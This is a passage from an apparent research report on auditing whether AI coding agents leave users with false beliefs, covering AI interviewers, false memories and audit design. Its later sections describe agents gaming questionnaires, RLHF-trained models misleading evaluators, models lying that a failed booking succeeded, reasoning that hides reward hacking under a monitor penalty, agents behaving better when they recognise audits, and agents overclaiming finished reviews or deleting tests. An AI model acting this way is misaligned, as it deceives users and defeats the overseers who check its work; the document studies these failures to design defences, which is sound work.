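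The median interview lasted between 28 and 29 minutes in both groups. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce each question and the human interviewers took 39, so the AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14. Students wrote about 65% more text in total for the AI. Their individual answers were shorter, at 112 characters compared with 150, but this difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions, so the AI's average partly reflects that limit.

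Two people rated a sample of the answers for relevance and specificity on a scale of 1 to 5. Relevance averaged 4.9 in both groups, and the study could rule out all but a tiny difference. Specificity averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the human interviewers, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of 0.7 points. Five students, all interviewed by the AI, skipped a total of 22 questions. Guven and colleagues used a small model that ran on their own computers, so a current frontier model would probably do better. Expert human interviewers would probably also do better than the ones in the study.

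To compare AI interviews with an ordinary survey, Wuttke and colleagues had 571 people in Germany discuss migration policy with an AI by text or voice, then answer standard survey questions on the same topic. The transcripts showed that groups with similar attitudes could think about migration in very different ways. People who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as the survey, but these ratings leave out anyone who disliked the interview enough to quit. Completion rates also differed between the text and voice versions.

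Liu and Yu compared 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human ones from an existing collection and found that the AI interviews were richer in information and more coherent. They measured richness by the statistical variety of the words, so a fluent account of a false memory could score as high as an account of a true one. In a smaller study, ten researchers each took part in both kinds of interview. They spoke more frankly to the AI about sensitive subjects such as academic integrity, while the human interviewers learned more about culture and emotion. In an article for Social Science Space (2026), specialists in qualitative research warn that ignoring AI's limitations could undermine research that depends on human connection.

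These studies measured how much people said, whether it was on topic and whether they liked the experience, but detecting false beliefs requires the coded answer to match what the person believes. A programmer who writes three detailed paragraphs about how the agent fixed the bug would score highly on length, relevance and specificity, whether they already believed that explanation or came up with it to satisfy the interviewer.

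The closest thing to a test of accuracy is an earlier study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, who used AI to conduct 395 interviews about investing in the stock market. According to Liu and Yu, the interviews produced deeper results than traditional methods, and participants preferred the AI to a human interviewer. Wuttke and colleagues report that the answers predicted individuals' behaviour six months later. This suggests that the interviews captured something real about those people, but it doesn't show how often an AI interviewer correctly identifies a particular belief, because an answer can also predict behaviour by revealing a preference or a habit.

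### The largest deployments

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has conducted far more interviews than any of these researchers. Anthropic (2025) introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer and tested it on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafted the questions and human researchers edited them. Claude then interviewed each participant for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7.

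Anthropic then invited users of its Claude app to be interviewed for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In one week of December 2025, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked everyone a set list of questions, with follow-ups that depended on their answers. It then sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations. People checked the quotations before publication.

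Anthropic's accounts of these projects don't include their cost. At $60 an hour, paying human interviewers for 80,508 conversations of 12.5 minutes would cost about $1 million, not counting scheduling or translation. Using an AI interviewer would save less in a belief audit, because the investigator still has to pay the respondents. Ten-minute interviews by human interviewers would add about $20,500 to the $46,400 cost of the audit of 2,052 programmers, and an AI interviewer would avoid most of that.

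Self-reports can differ from records of what people do, even when many people are interviewed. Among the professionals, 65% said AI's main role in their work was helping them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, only 47% of tasks were ones Claude helped with rather than did for the user. The samples contained different people, who may also have used other AI products or reworked Claude's output afterwards, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken.

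Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users through questionnaires, AI-led interviews and records of use, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). In 535 interviews, a quarter of participants aged 18 to 24 said that AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 or over. The questionnaires showed a slight fall in people's sense of competence over six months, but the records showed no link between this fall and how much they used Claude.

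Anthropic's privacy terms for recent interviews allow it to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their use of Claude. A belief audit would need a closer match between answers and records. For example, to establish that a programmer is wrong about a deleted test, an investigator needs the log of that session.

### False memories in witness interviews

An interviewer can create the false belief it is supposed to detect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group answered no questions before the memory test. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false assumption, such as that the robbers had arrived by car.

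One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered them in a conversation with a scripted chatbot. The last group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers had told it to treat the five false details as correct. When someone accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

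Everyone then took a memory test that included the five false details, and most took it again a week later. The table shows the average share of those details that people reported remembering.

| Questions before the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

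On the first day, the misleading questions raised the rate of false memories by about 11 percentage points even when asked on paper. Putting them in a scripted chat added another 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the comments added almost 10 more. The misleading wording and the comments therefore seem to have caused most of the increase. People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group.

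Chan and colleagues emphasise that these false memories were as common a week later. But false memories in the control group had almost doubled by then, so the chatbot's net effect fell from 25.6 points to 16.4. The memory test may have caused some of that increase, because it was where the control group first encountered the false details.

In a later experiment, described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who talked to a misleading chatbot also formed more false memories than people who talked to an honest one. They were less confident in their accurate memories too, an effect Chan and colleagues had not found. A misleading interviewer could therefore make respondents doubt things they had correctly noticed, such as a missing test.

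### Agreement, hints and summaries

No investigator would deliberately give an AI interviewer the instructions that Chan and colleagues used. But language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which can have a similar effect. If a programmer says that the agent fixed the bug and the interviewer replies "Great, so that's solved", the reply seems to confirm the programmer's claim. People may enjoy talking to an agreeable interviewer, so satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

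Follow-up questions can also lead people without stating anything false. In Anthropic's large study, many people began by talking about productivity, then mentioned family or free time when Claude asked what they hoped productivity would give them. Claude may have uncovered a deeper wish, or the question may have implied that productivity was not a good enough answer. The order of the main questions can also affect answers. Anthropic notes that asking about hopes before concerns may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and concerns.

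An interviewer that has access to the truth can give it away. Suppose a model has read the agent's log and asks "Are you sure?" after 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. A programmer who believes with probability 0.9 that the bug is fixed, and who has noticed this habit, should lower that probability when they hear the question to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56.$$

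The simplest protection is to withhold the log from the interviewer. The interviewer then can't ask about specific omissions, so the investigator should write fixed questions about those in advance. Anthropic included its hypotheses about each group of professionals in the instructions for planning their interviews. Leaving such hypotheses out would be safer in a belief audit, since they could shape the questions.

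Errors can also arise after the conversation, when the AI summarises it. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked people in Brazil to talk to a customised version of ChatGPT about their work, then submit the summary it wrote. They collected 66 summaries but not the conversations, so they could not check whether the summaries were faithful. Two summaries described *refactoring* (reorganising code without changing what it does), although they came from people listed as assigned to an interview about project management. Transcripts might have shown whether these people had opened the wrong interview or the model had written about the wrong topic.

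Subtler errors would be harder to notice. A programmer might say "The tests pass, so I suppose it's fine", and a summary might record that they confirmed the fix. Investigators should keep full transcripts, and whoever codes them should not know which report each programmer read. Human coders can disagree too. The two in Guven and colleagues' study gave the same specificity score to only 53% of answers, though 94% of their scores were within one point of each other.

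### When a model asks about itself

If Claude conducts the audit of a coding agent that is also a version of Claude, respondents may be reluctant to tell the interviewer that it misled them. Anthropic acknowledges a mild form of this problem in its interviews, where participants knew that an AI was asking them about their use of AI.

The model may also be a poor judge of its own work. Like a predictor built on the same model, an interviewer may share the agent's mistaken assumptions about programmers. It might ask fewer follow-up questions when a programmer praises the agent, or classify a doubtful answer as correct. The developer has a commercial interest in a low rate of false beliefs, and it controls the interviewer's instructions. The same concerns apply to a *sibling model* (another model from the same developer), because the two may share training data and methods.

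An investigator can measure whether models favour their own developer's agent by having two developers' models each interview people about both developers' agents. In the example below, programmers are randomly assigned to one of the four combinations of interviewer and agent. The table gives invented results for the share recorded as holding a false belief in each combination.

| | Interviewed by developer A's model | Interviewed by developer B's model |
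|---|---|---|
| Read a report by A's agent | 50% | 62% |
| Read a report by B's agent | 61% | 52% |

A's model finds 12 points less false belief about A's agent than B's model does, and B's model finds 9 points less about B's agent than A's model does. The average, 10.5 points, is the estimated favouritism. This estimate would not change if one agent misled more people than the other, or if one interviewer found fewer false beliefs about both agents. However, the estimate doesn't show whether the models are lenient towards their own developer's agent or harsh towards the competitor's.

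To find out whether respondents are being polite, the investigator can use the same interviewer for everyone but tell only half of them who developed it. If that half reports fewer false beliefs or complaints, knowing the developer has affected their answers. Using a third developer's model as the interviewer avoids the direct conflict of interest, but that model may still share assumptions with the one being studied.

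### Checking the interviewer

The first safeguard is to fix the wording of the most important questions. The platform that Gårdhus and colleagues built can ask main questions exactly as the researcher wrote them. In the deleted-test example, the investigator could begin with one open question, then ask everyone "How likely is it that the bug is fixed?" and only then allow free conversation. Since participants couldn't change their earlier answers, the follow-ups wouldn't affect the main result.

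An investigator can measure how much the conversation itself changes beliefs by randomly assigning people to answer the fixed question either before or after talking to the interviewer. If 62% of those who answer before the conversation hold the false belief but only 51% of those who answer after it do, the conversation has probably corrected some people. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 315 people per group, many more than took part in the comparison with human interviewers. The investigator can also randomly assign people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a plain questionnaire, and Gårdhus and colleagues' platform can assign them to different versions of an AI interview.

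Before questioning anyone, investigators can test the system on scripted respondents whose beliefs they have chosen. Gårdhus and colleagues' platform supports this with preset answers or simulated people, and Wuttke and colleagues had members of their team impersonate difficult respondents. For example, a scripted respondent might say that the bug is probably fixed but that they haven't looked at the code. The investigator can then check whether the interviewer stays neutral and whether the coder preserves the doubt. A scripted respondent's beliefs are fixed, so this test won't show how the interviewer influences real people.

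For that, an investigator can plant known beliefs in real people. One group of programmers reads a clear statement that a bug is fixed, and another reads that it isn't. Both then take part in the interview. Let $s$ be the share of the first group whom the coder records as believing that the bug is fixed, and $f$ the share of the second group whom the coder wrongly records as believing it. If interviews in the real audit record the false belief in a share $q$ of people, the corrected share is

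$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s = 0.85$ and $f = 0.05$, a recorded share of 54.6% implies a true share of 62%. The same errors would make a net false-belief rate of 40 points appear as 32. The correction assumes the errors are as common in the audit as in the test. They may be more common in the audit, because a belief that someone has just read in a plain sentence is easier to recover than one they half-formed from reading "all tests pass".

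Investigators have to repeat these tests whenever the interviewer changes. Shortly before their main study, Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, using instructions they had developed for GPT-4o. GPT-5 went off topic and asked too many follow-ups, so they went back to GPT-4o. An investigator who switched models between two monthly audits could mistake a change in the interviewer for a change in the agent.

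## Agents that learn the questionnaire

A developer who learns that an agent misleads people may try to fix it by training it to score better on the audit or by releasing only the versions that pass. Both methods favor higher scores, which an agent can get without anyone understanding its work better.

### A penalty for errors on known questions

An agent trained to avoid the false beliefs that an observer model predicts can exploit that model's mistakes. Suppose the developer removes this weakness by asking real observers. Let $K$ be the set of questions they answer, $b_k$ the probability that an observer gives to proposition $k$, and $x_k$ its truth (1 or 0). Training then maximises

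$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,V(\tau) - \lambda \sum_{k \in K} |b_k - x_k|\,\Big],$$

the expected task value minus a weight $\lambda$ times the observers' errors. The beliefs in this formula are real answers, but the sum covers only the questions in $K$. A false belief about anything else costs the agent nothing.

Suppose the only question is whether the bug has been fixed. After reading "all tests pass", the programmer believes with probability 0.9 that it has, and with probability 0.95 that the check for saved passwords is on, whatever the agent did. A real fix again takes 0.3 in effort, but the agent can save 0.1 by turning off the password check, which would otherwise reject part of the change. The last two columns use $\lambda = 1$.

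| What the agent does | Task value | Error about the bug | Error about the password check | Score, bug question only | Score, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fixes the bug, turns the check off | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Fixes the bug, leaves the check on | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Without a penalty, the agent deletes the test. When it is penalized for the programmer's error about the bug, it fixes the bug but turns off the password check. The measured error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the programmer's total error about the bug and the password check rises from 0.95 to 1.05. A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ wouldn't help, because fixing the bug produces the same measured error whether or not the agent also turns off the check. If the programmer is also asked about the password check, the agent's best choice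 is to fix the bug and leave the check on.

The penalty did get the bug fixed, and an agent has no reason to cause false beliefs about matters not on the questionnaire unless it gains something from them. Training it to be clear about some things might even make it clearer about others. The developer can find out only by asking about things the training didn't cover. Abdulhai and colleagues tested their more honest house seller on 2,400 dialogues kept out of its training, but they used the same measure they had trained it on, which covered a fixed list of features. The low score of 0.11 shows that the training carried over to new conversations, but the measure didn't cover a buyer's beliefs about anything not on the list, such as whether the street is noisy.

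### Better scores without better understanding

An agent might learn to report the items on the questionnaire and little else. If the six questions about the deleted test never changed, the agent could open its reports with six accurate sentences that answer them. Readers would score well, and because the report seemed frank, they might assume that nothing else had gone wrong.

Observers can also learn the expected answers without understanding them. A programmer who reads "bug status: unresolved" can repeat the phrase on a questionnaire and still release the program, not realising that it will crash for customers. Asking what will happen when a customer uses the program would distinguish this programmer from one who understands the problem.

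The score can also improve because of a change in who answers or when they answer. Suppose an agent misleads 30 of 100 users, and 20 of those 30 give up before they reach the questionnaire. Only 10 of the remaining 80 hold the false belief, so the measured rate is 12.5%. An agent could also correct a false impression just before the questionnaire, after the user has accepted the code.

Schools have similar problems when they reward teachers for exam results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a randomised trial in Kenya in which teachers could win prizes for their pupils' scores and lost out if pupils missed the exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework. More pupils sat the exams, although the dropout rate stayed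 the same.

### Training on the approval of evaluators

Most developers already train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the approach that led the simulated robot to fake its grasp. An automated stand-in for human evaluators usually supplies the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. They trained one small model to argue for an answer to a question about a long text, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

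Training made the model's output more convincing but hardly more correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the output on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
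| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctness, the models' errors misled evaluators far less often. This supports comparing observers' answers with the truth, rather than rewarding an agent because observers are satisfied.

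These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later article from ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the code for the question task. The code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the automated judge that supplied the reward was not given the text. Training under these conditions could teach a model to sound correct but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

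When the reviewers repeated the training with the general chatbot preferences, a newer model and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not retrain the programming model, whose code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, or repeat the human evaluations. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

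### Training on the approval of users

Unlike with hired evaluators, the model can learn something about each user from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user could see only what the model wrote. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

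Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. If users had been asked only whether the booking had succeeded, their answers would have shown an improvement, although the model was still misleading them to avoid admitting the error.

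In another task, users discussed personal problems, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Real users may give subtler clues than the simulated ones did, but the result suggests that an agent could consistently mislead a small group even if the average rate of false belief is low. An audit of 300 random users would include about six people from a group that makes up 2% of users.

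Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. Investigators can preserve this advantage by not telling the agent who will answer the questions. However, if they show reports to substitutes for real users, those reports should be ones the agent wrote for a wide range of real users, including inexperienced ones.

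### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Something similar has happened with the reasoning that models write before they answer. Developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning.

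Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

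This is only an analogy for training on observers' beliefs. Training can directly change the reasoning a model writes, but an agent can change an observer's belief only by influencing the observer. The model also risked a penalty by mentioning a shortcut, whereas an agent penalized for false beliefs would reduce its penalty by admitting that a test is missing. The agent should therefore have less incentive to conceal what the listed questions cover. The run was small, involved no human observers and did not contribute to any production model.

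OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that light training against a monitor of the model's reasoning can produce more capable and better-aligned agents. But Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that with enough training, models learn to hide their intentions from the monitor. He concludes that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect its misbehaviour. For a belief audit, this would mean keeping the questions and answers out of training.

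Developers may break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic unintentionally trained against its models' chain of thought. Redwood Research adds that protecting this reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, so the company might guard an audit more carefully. Even so, having an outside organisation hold the questions would be safer than relying on the developer to keep them separate.

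But applying this rule without exception would also prevent the developer from correcting the problems the audit finds. A compromise is to retire questions after each audit, let the developer train the agent on them, and measure the result with different questions. Suppose this training reduces the net false-belief rate from 40 points to 10 on the retired questions, but only from 40 to 34 on similar questions the developer has never seen. Then the agent has mostly learned the retired questions, because only 6 points of the 30-point improvement carried over to the new ones.

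### Unpredictable questions

A secret question can protect a belief even if investigators seldom ask it. In the two-proposition example, turning off the password check saves the agent 0.1 but increases the programmer's error about the check by 0.9. If investigators ask about the check with probability $q$, the honest fix has the higher expected score when $0.9q > 0.1$, so asking in one session in eight is enough. This works only if training includes the resulting penalties and the agent can't predict when investigators will ask the question.

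One way to make questions unpredictable is to draw them at random from a large pool. The pool should cover many subjects, since 200 questions about tests would not detect false beliefs about passwords.

Investigators can instead write new questions from the log after each session. This is the best way to cover unusual omissions, but the questions can still be predictable. In Wen and colleagues' programming study, evaluators wrote their own tests after seeing each program. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few tests with simple inputs, and the training reward was based on similar tests. Several question writers with different backgrounds would be harder to anticipate than one.

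Questions written for one session also make it hard to compare results between agents or across months, because the questions vary in difficulty. A questionnaire could include a few fixed questions to track changes over time and new ones to check whether progress on the fixed questions is real.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that had replaced its test. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, then returned to its earlier level within a few years. The researchers then gave pupils the old test, and their scores were about half a school year lower than when teachers had been preparing pupils for it. The new test was informative at first, but teachers adapted to it within a few years, and an agent in training could adapt to a questionnaire much faster.

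### What repeated audits reveal

If each audit draws $m$ questions at random from a pool of $M$ and the developer sees them afterwards, the expected share of the pool that the developer has seen after $t$ audits is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{M}\right)^t.$$

If each audit uses 10 questions from a pool of 200, ten audits reveal 40% of the pool and 45 reveal 90%. At one audit a month, reaching 90% would take nearly four years. If the developer scores training sessions with questions from the same pool, 45 sessions would reveal as much, and they might take minutes.

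Scores can leak information even when the questions stay secret. Suppose the investigators choose 10 of 200 known questions and use the same 10 every time. There are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ possible sets. Pass-or-fail results can't identify the right set in fewer than 55 audits, but nine scores given as whole percentages could in theory be enough. Sampling error would make this much slower in practice. Publishing a separate result for each question would speed it up, so investigators should report as little detail as the developer needs.

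A developer can also pass by testing many versions of an agent, without learning anything about the questions. Suppose a version passes if no more than 10% of 300 observers hold a false belief. A version with a true rate of 12% has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck, and a developer who tests ten such versions has an 83% chance that at least one will pass. To reduce this risk, investigators can limit the number of attempts, or question a new sample about any version that passes and use only the second result.

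### Sessions that the agent recognises as audits

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the agent can tell which sessions investigators will audit. If it recognises 60% of the audited sessions and misleads nobody in those, a true net false-belief rate of 40 points will appear as 16. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully engaged the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat some users differently without anyone intending it. An agent could learn to respond to signs of an audit in the same way, though their experiments did not test this.

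Staged sessions are the easiest for an agent to recognise because the tasks may be unusually neat, or the files may belong to a company that doesn't exist. Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing which real sessions to audit only after they have ended. Investigators should also keep the questions out of any conversation or file that the agent can read. Pausing a session to question the user could alert an agent that is still running.

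Investigators can test whether an agent behaves differently when it expects its user to be questioned by telling it to expect this in a random half of staged sessions. If 12% of users hold the false belief in those sessions and 40% in the others, the announcement has reduced the rate by 28 percentage points, and audits that the agent recognises will make it look more honest than it is. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have recognised every session as a test. They would then need to compare the staged sessions with real ones that involve similar tasks.

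## Asking the users of deployed agents

Suppose the company that sells the coding agent wants to audit sessions its customers have already finished. It has to select a session at random, find out from the logs what the agent did, ask the programmer what they believe, compare the answer with the truth, correct the programmer if necessary and report the result. Sessions drop out at almost every step, and the ones that remain may differ from those that dropped out.

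### Selecting sessions and getting permission

Customers won't answer questions after every session. LinkedIn waited at least 30 days between emailed surveys of the same member, and at least 90 days before repeating a survey (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019, *Scalable Online Survey Framework*). Such limits bias a simple random sample toward occasional users, because frequent users soon become ineligible.

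LinkedIn solved this by dividing members into random groups and surveying the groups in turn. A company auditing an agent could do the same, then pick one session from each user. If one programmer ran 60 sessions in a month and another ran 2, the first programmer's answer should count 30 times as much in an estimate for all sessions.

The log may be gone by the time investigators need it. Anthropic's *Data usage*, which covers its coding agent Claude Code, gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers and a zero-retention option for some organisations. The organisations that choose zero retention may have the most sensitive code, so an audit run by the developer could miss the most damaging false beliefs.

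Claude Code already has a survey that could be adapted for a belief audit. It asks users how Claude is doing in the session and records only their rating. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, it uploads the conversation, the raw log and the transcripts of any subagents (agents that the main agent delegates work to). Anthropic says it does not train its models on these ratings and transcripts, which would also help keep the agent from learning an audit's questions. Users can turn the survey off.

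In a belief audit, the request for the transcript should also come after the questions, because it could make the programmer suspect that something went wrong. But some programmers will answer the questions and then refuse to share the transcript. The company could avoid this by recruiting a panel of users who give permission in advance, though volunteers may not be typical. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), people who said they would probably join a survey panel that combined humans and AI had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.63 vs. 3.13). Such people might also believe an agent's reports more readily.

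### Establishing what the agent did

Some propositions are easy to check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a comparison of an agent's final message with its command log. The comparison counts sessions in which the agent claims that the tests pass without having run any, or runs a destructive command and never mentions it. The second check could flag the deleted test, even though "all tests pass" is true.

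Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used logs to check whether agents had read every file they were asked to review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs with twelve models, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file, so a user who believed the claim could be wrong about the code as well as about what the agent had read.

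Even this check required combining the main agent's log with the subagents' records, which different products store in different ways. Other actions may leave no record at all. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find problems in 20,574 real sessions. When the model then checked its 29,896 findings against the evidence, it rejected 13,778. In 36% of the rejected cases, the model had reported that the agent didn't do something that the agent might have done outside the chat log.

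An accurate log can also fail to show whether an agent's claim was true. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them. For 56 of these (14%), the records did not establish the true state of the work. In another case, an agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check in the log was for the previous version. Investigators therefore need the log, a copy of the files and, where possible, the running program.

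Some questions need an expert, and even an expert may not be able to answer them. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection attributed a program's lack of sound to a single audio component. A later fix worked, but it bypassed several components at once, so it didn't show which one was responsible. An investigator could run a new experiment to find out. Otherwise, the audit should count the proposition as unresolved and report how many such cases it left out.

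Automated checkers can reduce the work. Yang and colleagues built one that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of real reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The language model it uses caught only 60% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. But a claim checker is less suited to finding omissions.

Reports of complete success deserve the most attention. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion. With so few reports, the true rate of contradiction in this group could still be as high as 13%, so investigators should sample some of these reports too.

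### Who replies

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who could rate each reply from a coding assistant with a thumbs up or down. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. If 2% of users answered a belief question, the company would have to ask users about roughly 34,000 sessions per group to get the 683 answers each group needed in the earlier example. A direct invitation might get more responses than a rating button. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness in Remote Collaboration* (2021), 27% of the employees invited to a workplace survey replied.

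More replies do not necessarily mean a more accurate result. Let $\rho$ be the share of users who reply, $\theta_r$ the rate of false belief among them and $\theta_n$ the rate among everyone else. The rate among those who reply differs from the true rate by

$$(1-\rho)(\theta_r-\theta_n).$$

If the rate of false belief differs by 20 points between people who reply and people who don't, the error is 19.6 points when 2% reply and still 14.6 points when 27% reply. Without assuming anything about the people who don't reply, the company can learn almost nothing from a 2% response rate. If half of those who reply hold the false belief, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

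The distortion can be large in ratings of AI systems. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose raw feedback implied that 34% of its responses were good, when the corrected estimate was 83%. Unhappy users had apparently been much more likely to respond. That pattern isn't universal. Sharma and colleagues report that about 76% of the ratings Claude users gave in October 2024 were positive, though they warn that people who give ratings are a self-selected group.

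In a belief audit, the bias would probably hide false beliefs. A programmer who discovers the deleted test has a reason to complain but no longer believes the bug is fixed. A programmer who is still misled thinks the session went well and may see no point in replying. For the same reason, companies can't rely on signs of annoyance in users' messages to find false beliefs. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, many more than users rated, but they note that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that users objected to, so their figures exclude false beliefs that nobody noticed.

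Weighting the answers can correct for differences that the company can observe, such as how often customers use the agent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 81.4% of people who completed a long survey about AI assistants used them daily, compared with 28.7% of those who completed only part of it. The company can correct for a gap like this by giving occasional users' answers more weight, but it can't do the same for differences in how suspicious customers are, because it doesn't know how suspicious each one is.

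A Norwegian survey about work during the pandemic shows how serious such hidden differences can be. Researchers linked everyone invited to official records, so they knew the employment outcomes even of people who didn't reply. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, people who replied differed substantially from those who didn't, and adjusting for many known characteristics did little to close the gap. Offering more money raised participation but also increased the bias.

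The researchers had varied the payments at random, and an auditor could do the same to detect the problem. Some programmers would be offered nothing, some $5 and some $20 for taking part, whatever they answered. If the rate of false belief differs between these groups, willingness to reply is related to what people believe. Equal rates would be reassuring, but the auditor would still learn nothing about people who never saw the invitation.

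### What users remember and what they say in general

A programmer who replies a week later may have forgotten the session or learned the truth when the program crashed. The company can choose at random whether to ask each user within an hour, after a day or after a week. If the rate of false belief falls from 62% to 50% with a longer delay, the company may be able to tell from the logs of later sessions how many programmers found the deleted test in the meantime. Showing programmers the agent's report again would refresh their memory, but it could also mislead them a second time.

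The question should be about one session, because people's general opinions of agents are a poor substitute for their beliefs about that session. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they use and surveyed 115. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking, but 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave. At least 41 of the 115 gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since someone may understand agents well enough to distrust what they report. One interviewee trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to."

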